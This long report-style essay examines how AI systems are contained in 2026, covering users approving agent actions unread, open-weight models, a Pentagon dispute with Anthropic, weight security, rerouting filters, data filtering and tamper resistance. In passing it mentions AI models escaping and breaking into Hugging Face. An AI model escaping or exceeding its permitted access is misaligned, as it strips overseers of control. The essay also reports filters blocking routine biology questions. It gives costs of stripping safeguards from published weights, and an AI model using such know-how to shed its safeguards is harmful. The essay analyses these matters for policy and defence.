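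In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, sometimes without being asked. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's rival agent, Muse, spread faster. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in six weeks.

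Many of the people who set up a Muse account may never have connected their email or a bank card to it. But if only one in ten did, a million people became responsible for containing it within six weeks, and most of them had presumably never thought about containment.

### How often people let agents act alone

The best data come from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, a programming agent that at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Its data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025.

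| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. In the approval figures, "new" means people with fewer than 50 sessions, and in the interruption figures it means people with about 10. The figure of over 40% is for people with about 750 sessions.

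Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from checking every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). An interruption also comes too late if the agent has just deleted something. And people who run 750 sessions in five months are unusually keen users, who may have been more willing than most to trust the agent from the start.

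Anthropic also had Claude assess 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, partly because nobody can easily approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

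Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They kept 203 of 583 responses after removing duplicates, bots and people who had rushed. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. The seven kinds included reading secret files and running destructive commands.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving an agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Approving actions without close review was more common among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues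 adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers whose software could physically hurt someone if it failed also reported doing this more than the rest for six of the seven kinds of action.

The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the percentages may not apply to programmers in general. The survey also found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. A company that wants to know where its agents are running unsupervised should therefore look at who is using them as well as what they use them for.

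### Why approval requests stop working

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a problem by itself. To see whether people would notice a dangerous one, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through the session, the software showed each tester a request for a clearly dangerous command, which it would not have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

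Laziness is only part of why users approve requests without reading them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. A user who reads them all spends about five and a half hours for each dangerous command they find. That is worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a month's work, but not if it would have destroyed an hour's work. If most of the damage would fall on other people (a small *s* in the release condition), a selfish user has even less reason to read.

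Repetition makes this worse, because people who have approved 50 harmless requests in a row expect the next one to be harmless too, and eventually they click before they read. Many then turn off the requests altogether. Anthropic found that by mid-2026, 62% of users had waived approval for commands at some point, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

Reading a request before approving it may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of those cases the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request did not make the consequences clear (some cases had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves everything in the script.

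*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may show that people are tired rather than what they want. Software that learns from a user's past approvals can therefore learn the wrong lesson. Asking people to write their own rules in advance is not an easy solution. In an experiment cited in the paper, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than asking about each action or having an AI model review it.

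Fewer, more informative requests for approval would probably work better. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, so people do pay attention when they have something worth judging.

Anthropic instead automated the check with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so people guarding their own files may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do more than six times as well to match the classifier. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

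### Companies that download their models

Companies also become keepers when they download open weights. After a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported in November 2026 that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. According to the report, as cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), paid access to American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. In August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

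Companies use these models for ordinary work. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the developers or had a contract with them, so the developers cannot step in if something goes wrong.

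The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China worry mostly about China. They compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They also describe a more immediate danger from cyberattacks. An American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the chairmen estimate that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. In South Korea, according to press reports they cite, an attacker had just breached several large banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

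Uren calls the report "a bit handwavy" about the risks to companies that use the models, because any AI system could have hidden flaws. He likes its proposal for a national effort to build competitive American open-weight models. That could well reduce dependence on China, but it would not reduce the number of people who control copies of a model. An American model running on a DoorDash server or an attacker's would be just as far beyond its developer's control as a Chinese one.

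### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Government customers can threaten to use legal powers, as well as to take their business elsewhere, if a company won't remove limits. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US military for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In January 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement and for which he considered current AI too unreliable. He wrote that the Department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act.

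The government carried out the first threat. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record justifying these actions "slim". In August the court ruled that the designation violated the First Amendment.

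But the government had issued a second designation under another law, and in September a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one. The judges accepted that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the law did not require Anthropic to have bad intentions (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The majority also concluded that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

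The Pentagon has a good argument for buying from someone else. An elected government answers to voters for how it fights and a software company does not, and no general wants to find out during a battle that a supplier objects. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026), Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company". The argument is much weaker as a reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for unrelated work, especially since Anthropic had offered to help the military move to another supplier.

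The two sides also describe different limits. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei's two exceptions were considerably narrower.

When a state behaves this way, *G* in the developer's release condition also includes the penalty that the developer avoids by giving in. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars, but kept the limits and still raised $81.3 billion from investors in November. A smaller company might not have survived the same treatment.

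Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may not have changed what the military can do with AI. TechYes (2026) wrote in February that OpenAI and xAI had reportedly already accepted those terms. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If that holds in practice, Anthropic lost a customer over limits that OpenAI managed to keep; otherwise, the Pentagon got what it wanted from another company.

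### Gradual disempowerment

Almost all the handovers described here made sense to the people who made them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such decisions could together cause humanity to lose control over its future, even if no AI ever disobeyed anyone.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but economies and governments also need people to function. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers, who are mostly the same people, account for about 70% of spending. Companies therefore make what people want, and a government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content.

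If AI does most of the work, this dependence disappears and people's deliberate influence weakens. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with software, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Like Sotala, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep the process going. Companies that grow rich from AI can then use their money to influence the laws that might have slowed them down. People may end up living comfortably but deciding little or, in the worse outcome, unable to afford land or energy because AI systems put both to more profitable use.

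Containing each system would not prevent this, because every system could stay within the limits its keeper set. Chan and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2023, warning that more agentic systems could weaken people's collective power to make decisions.

The approval data fit the first part of the argument, since people hand over more control as they gain experience, even when they know the risks. But customers also spend money and effort on limits. DoorDash treats all output from its Chinese models as untrusted and checks it with several overlapping safeguards. About 80% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 53% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues restricted what their agents could reach. Those developers were also asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and more than half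 of their answers were requests for firm bounds, visible actions or ways to undo them. Customers will therefore pay for safeguards, so a careful company need not always lose to a careless one.

What customers buy depends on who would be hurt. The last column here is a judgment from the release condition, not a measurement.

| What goes wrong | Who bears most of the harm | Customer's reason to pay for prevention |
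|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the user's files | The user | Strong |
| An agent leaks a company's customer records | The people in the records, and the company if it is sued | Fairly strong |
| An agent attacks a stranger's computer | The stranger | Weak |
| People in general lose influence | Everyone, a little at a time | Almost none |

The market is therefore good evidence against a future full of reckless agents that ruin their own users, but it does little to rule out gradual disempowerment. Auto mode, for example, protects users better than they protected themselves by clicking to approve actions, but it does this by taking another decision away from them.

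The weakest part of the argument is its claim that the loss would be permanent. So far, people have been able to take back what they handed over, though slowly. OpenAI needed about six months to retire GPT-4o after the first protests. IANS reports that DoorDash thinks it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. The Pentagon gave itself until the end of September, almost seven months after the designation, to stop using Anthropic's products, and meanwhile used Claude in the war with Iran. All three had other models to turn to and people who still knew how to make the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people for work that AI will soon do, and if they are right, the next reversal will take longer.

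## Technical designs meant to survive the wish to release, 2020–2026

People who loosen containment usually want something the limits keep from them, such as income, free time or a cure. A developer can prepare by giving them most of what they want while the system stays contained, or by making release slow and difficult. Developers and researchers have tried both since 2020. They designed most of these protections to stop users and thieves, and few restrain the developer.

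### Structured access

OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, but from 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved customers send the model text and get text back. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats this service as an early example of a general method. The method combines use controls, which limit who may use a model and for what, with modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or copying the model to get around those limits.

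A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients, for example, can leave the medical knowledge in and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. This works only if customers never get the weights. Withholding part of a published system is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it without restriction.

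Structured access makes it harder for users to remove limits, and it also weakens the developer's reason to publish. OpenAI had no product to lose when it gave away GPT-2, but publishing GPT-3 would have given away something it could sell. Shevlane acknowledges that commerce was part of the motive for withholding GPT-3, along with fear of mass-produced disinformation. The commercial motive makes the safeguard sturdier because it does not depend on anyone's conscience, but it also gives the developer a reason to admit more customers and permit more uses.

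The main drawbacks are that outsiders cannot study the model freely and that the developer gains power over everyone who relies on it. Shevlane suggests letting researchers test the model without giving them a copy, and having governments or other bodies decide who gets access.

A rival can also imitate a model offered as a service through "distillation", which means collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. If this works, the rival controls the new model and can set whatever limits it likes. DeepSeek reportedly distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, and had not commented on the accusation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes one defense. A small model rewrites much of the text that Anthropic's main model produces between the steps of a task, so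 that a model trained on it learns less. Anthropic found that this clearly helped for programming and hacking, with mixed results for biology, and described the defense as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it.

### Guarding the weights

Structured access fails if somebody steals the weights. RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal them and proposed five levels of security, from ordinary precautions that stop only amateurs to isolated networks meant to stop the most capable states. It estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and using an existing flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, while the best-funded state hackers would have more than an 80% chance.

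In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 controls on its model weights, including a rule that two people must authorize any access to the weights. This rule directly guards against an employee who has taken a bribe or decided that the model should be free. The same protection cut the annual risk from 9.6% to 0.4% in the earlier example of ten employees.

Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Large models have so much data to copy that a low limit makes theft slow. For example, if the weights fill one terabyte, a plausible size, a thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs less than three hours to copy them. At one megabyte a second, the theft takes almost 12 days, which gives security staff more time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them tight enough to work even against an intruder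 who had taken over much of its network.

Security slows research. By mid-2025, OpenAI was keeping internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and staff could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues cleared for it. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI replied that it invested heavily in security. In August 2026, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, which suggests that security had been understaffed.

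Even good protection has gaps. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic excludes attacks by states with the best hacking tools and by sophisticated insiders, and argues that no frontier developer can yet stop them. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December that assessments placed both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Level 3 should stop organized criminals and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it down into 262 controls a developer could put in place within six to 12 months, so two of the richest companies in the field could presumably have reached it by December if they had started earlier.

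Developers also have to protect their know-how, which isn't stored in a single file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal a valuable technique. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Such a device could capture information about how to build the next model, though not a model's weights.

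None of these controls restrains the company's leaders. If they decide to publish the weights, two authorized people will approve the transfer and the limit on outgoing data will go up.

### Rerouting and narrow products

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched its flagship model, Fable, on most tasks at a 20% lower price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both under pressure to earn a return on huge investments while competing with cheap Chinese models. Opus 5.5 shows how a developer under such pressure can sell a very capable model while withholding some of its abilities.

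Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request, along with any files, search results and stored memories that the model reads. If a classifier flags something, Opus 5.5 usually hands the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the rules:

| Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers |
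| Virology, toxicology or molecular design with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
| Certain work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

The user sees a notice that the model has changed. The weaker model has its own filters and may refuse as well.

Rerouting is better than refusal because most of the people a classifier flags are harmless. Suppose 10 of every million biology questions come from someone dangerous, and a classifier flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 questions, of which about 10 are dangerous. Refusing them all would turn away roughly 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. Rerouting still gives the harmless people an answer, though a worse one.

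Safeguards may still annoy users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, and Silicon Canals reported that the filters caught routine ones about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines. The site also reported that a separate safeguard had made Fable 5's answers about AI development worse without any notice to users, and that Anthropic disclosed this only in a 319-page document. That was a bad design, because people who don't know an answer has been weakened can't complain or look for a better one.

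In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut the number of switches by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic still did not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development. Filters can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

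A narrow product offers only some of a model's abilities. Google's image-recognition service, for instance, can identify only the faces of particular celebrities, and Google limits which customers may use the feature. A narrow product suits customers who need one job done, but the developer loses those who want a general assistant. The developer will also get constant requests from customers willing to pay for one more feature.

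Both designs withstand pressure from users who want the dangerous abilities and from a company that wants income from the rest, but both leave the complete model intact behind the filter. Fable 5, the public product, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

A developer can avoid this by making two versions of a model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of a model during training. The developer can then cut that part out of the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. The complete version still needs guarding, but fewer people and computers have to handle it.

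### What a contained product has to earn

These designs can change whether the release condition is met. In the first section's example, a company released a system because it expected to gain $2 billion by doing so, and its own expected cost was $0.5 billion. The example assumed that the contained system earned nothing.

Suppose the company can instead sell a contained version that earns 90% as much, or $1.8 billion. Release now brings in only $0.2 billion more:

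$0.2 billion < 1% × 5% × $1 trillion = $0.5 billion

The company keeps the system contained because that is the more profitable choice, even though it would still bear only 5% of the damage.

The contained version needs to earn at least 75% as much as the released one for this to work. It can also carry some risk. If it were a tenth as likely to cause the disaster, release would add $0.45 billion to the company's expected cost, still more than $0.2 billion. Society's expected harm would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

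The 90% figure is invented but not absurd for a general model. Most people who pay for one want help with programming, writing or office work, which the filters rarely affect. A company that sells mainly to drug developers or security researchers would lose much more.

The result can fail in two ways. A company that puts the chance of disaster below 0.4% will release anyway, because its estimate of the cost of a release is then less than $0.2 billion. And if a rival sells an unrestricted system and takes enough customers to reduce the contained version's earnings to half of what release would bring, the gain from release rises to $1 billion and containment no longer pays.

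Higher sales do not restrain an engineer who believes that the model deserves its freedom or that everyone has a right to its weights. Such an engineer does not care that the company already earns $1.8 billion from it, and the profit might even make the confinement look more like exploitation.

A desperate keeper may be able to get what they need from a system without releasing it. A dying patient with a 10% chance of survival might release a system to raise that chance to 15%, but would have no reason to if supervised use raised it to 20%. However, Fable 5's filters restrict drug design, among other subjects, so containment may block the help that desperate patients want. Programs that give vetted researchers fuller access could reduce this problem. They would not help with a government that is losing a war, since it probably wants the system for the attacks that the filters are meant to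 prevent.

### Protections that stay in published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only safeguards built into the weights can last. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if removing it takes a lot of retraining. They usually measure the retraining in steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, or in tokens, the words or pieces of words in the retraining text.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attempts to retrain a model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. The safeguard held up against a wide range of tests, most of them 500 steps long, but was less reliable against kinds of retraining that TAR had not simulated. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies in which TAR struggled to resist retraining and also made models less fluent and worse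 at unrelated tasks.

*Deep Ignorance* tested the simpler idea of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) after filtering the training text to remove material related to biological weapons. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version, which passed some of the suspicious documents to a classifier, added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

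The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best earlier methods. But they could still use dangerous information if someone gave them a document containing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse.

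Ten thousand steps is not many, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. The right text is harder to get. The collection used for these tests contains 24,453 documents and, together with related material, cost more than $200,000 to produce, which most amateurs could not afford but any government could.

Maiwald and colleagues tried filtering on protein models instead of language models, removing virus proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting how viruses behave but stayed about as good at everything else, and the effect grew with model size. Undoing it in the largest model cost between $47 and $79 and took at least 30 times as much computing as in a model one twentieth the size. If that trend continued, another twentyfold increase in size would raise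 the cost to a few thousand dollars, which a small laboratory could afford.

Other researchers have made filtering more thorough. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. This set back their largest models' learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. The figure measures how little the models knew when training ended, so it doesn't show that the knowledge is hard to put back.

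Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested exactly that. They also added a new step, in which training regularly pushes the model away from medical text while it learns everything else. They then counted how many millions of tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
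|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to restore as document filtering did, and its advantage grew with size, which is encouraging. It did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject. And 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had learned from, so "20 times as hard" is still easy. (These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the tests differ. Predicting medical prose is a lower bar than answering specialist questions.)

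A model can be slow to retrain and still contain the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes rearranging an unfiltered model's internal numbers in a way that left its answers unchanged but made it slower to retrain than a filtered model. A developer therefore needs more than a retraining test to show that a model is safe to publish.

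Filtering lowers *p*, the probability of harm in the release condition, but leaves the keeper's wish to release as strong as before. If it cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, the company's expected cost would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.05 billion, which would make publishing more attractive. Society's expected loss from publishing would also fall, from $10 billion to $1 billion. Filtering therefore helps if the developer was going to publish anyway, but it does harm if a weak filter persuades a developer to publish a model that it would otherwise have kept.

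### Which motives each design resists

The ratings below are judgments based on the release condition and the evidence above.

| Design | Company seeking profit or fearing a rival | Employee acting from conviction or for a bribe | Criminals and terrorists | Desperate government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Some: the service earns money | Little | Some: the developer can close accounts | Little |
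| Weight security | None: the leaders control it | Strong against one person, weak against several | Fairly strong | Little |
| Rerouting | Strong while the limited product sells | Little: some staff can bypass it | Some | Little |
| Narrow product | Strong while the limited product sells | Little | Some | Little |
| Data filtering | None, but publication does less harm | Some: leaked weights do less harm | Some: they need data and skill | Little |
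| Tamper-resistant training | None | Little | Little so far | Little |

The last column is the weakest, because a government can steal weights, pay for retraining and give orders to a developer within its borders. No column covers misplaced confidence. A team that is sure its system is safe will see most of these designs as an unnecessary expense, although a filter already applied to the training data will keep working whatever the team believes.

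### Whether the developer can switch it all off

The central objection to these designs is that whoever builds a safeguard can remove it. Developers already remove safeguards for internal tests, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could misuse the resulting models.

A company can turn off a safeguard without noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not block anything on the platforms where outside contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms, had some 133 million exchanges there (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had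 kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Still, if a safeguard can be off for 11 months by accident, turning it off on purpose would not be difficult.

Making containment cheaper is the best response when the motive for release is money, because a company has little reason to switch off safeguards that cost it almost nothing. Safeguards are not yet that cheap. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the company needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But the 85% cut in unwanted switches on Fable 5 shows how quickly safeguards can become less disruptive for customers.

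Containment that is easy to apply can also bring a release forward. Anthropic explains that without its very broad biology filter, it would have had to delay Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. With the filter, it released a model with dangerous abilities sooner, and the public's safety during those weeks or months depended on how well the filter worked. This may well have been worthwhile, but a company that compares a filtered release only with an unfiltered one will overlook the option of waiting.

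A safeguard can also work by delaying release. One that takes months to undo gives people time to calm down and others time to object, and it makes release less valuable. Suppose the $2 billion comes in evenly over the 12 months before rivals catch up. If undoing the safeguard took nine of those months, only $0.5 billion would be left to gain, which is no more than the company's expected cost.

No current design delays the developer for nearly that long. The developer has the data it filtered out and the computers to retrain on it, so it could restore the knowledge in days or less. Existing delays come from procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it reaches the public, and the company admits that its new requirements slow releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical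 capabilities* (August 2026) reports a two-week pause in part of the company's training. The managers who impose such delays can also shorten them, but even a short delay may be enough to stop a desperate keeper, since one with only days left cannot wait two weeks.

Splitting authority means that no single person or group can switch a safeguard off. Requiring two people works well against a lone employee. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company built that stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, though a determined employee would be harder to stop. Splitting authority is less convincing at the top of a company. At OpenAI, the safety group, the leaders who can overrule it and the board committee that oversees both are all part of the same organization.

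Someone outside the company would need to hold part of the authority. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose that developers write a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to justify the argument's assumptions, including that the weights are secure. Auditors would keep checking whether the argument still held and withdraw their approval if it did not. A company that quietly turned off a filter would then lose its permission to operate the system, but only if it needed the auditors' approval to operate and the auditors found out, which embedded evaluators could help with.

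## Models withheld, launched and shelved, April to November 2026

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government each held back AI models that people would have paid to use. Most of these models, or closely related ones, reached the public within about two months. Models could still run while they were being withheld, and the year's best-known escape involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

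### Mythos Preview

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company instead gave access to a consortium of technology companies, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before hackers had anything as capable. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. An Economist article carried by Mint mentions one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

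Anthropic gave up the revenue from public sales during the wait. It also agreed to cover the first $100 million of its partners' use. After that, it charged them five times the price of its Opus models, so if it counted the $100 million at list prices, providing that use probably cost it much less. It could afford to wait because its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a little over three months.

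On June 9, after a nine-week wait, Anthropic released Fable 5, the filtered public version of the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had made wider access conditional on better safeguards, so the restraint ended in the way it had announced. Competitive pressure against waiting was also about to increase. By late June, OpenAI was describing its own GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of hacking skill.

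The head start was probably worth having. If Fable 5's filters worked, it lasted five months rather than the nine weeks, because a Chinese model that built cyberattacks about as well wasn't available to download until September. That much time is useful to Apple or Google, which were both partners, but much less useful to a hospital that updates its computers once a year.

### The government's order

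Three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

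The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic looked at a demonstration and found that it had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak.

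That is a strong objection to this particular order. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and it thought someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. A government that waited for proof of such a jailbreak might act too late. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so through a transparent legal process and on technical evidence.

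The government lifted the curbs some weeks later, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Mythos stayed limited to certain trusted American organizations. OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it only to a small group of partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. It launched the model publicly in July, after more testing and meetings with officials. Elon Musk's company released its leading model, Grok 4.5, the same week.

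Neither company chose these delays, so the delays are weak evidence of what developers do when governments don't intervene. They do show that a state can close a public service within hours, and that its wishes can change quickly. A few months earlier, the same government had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

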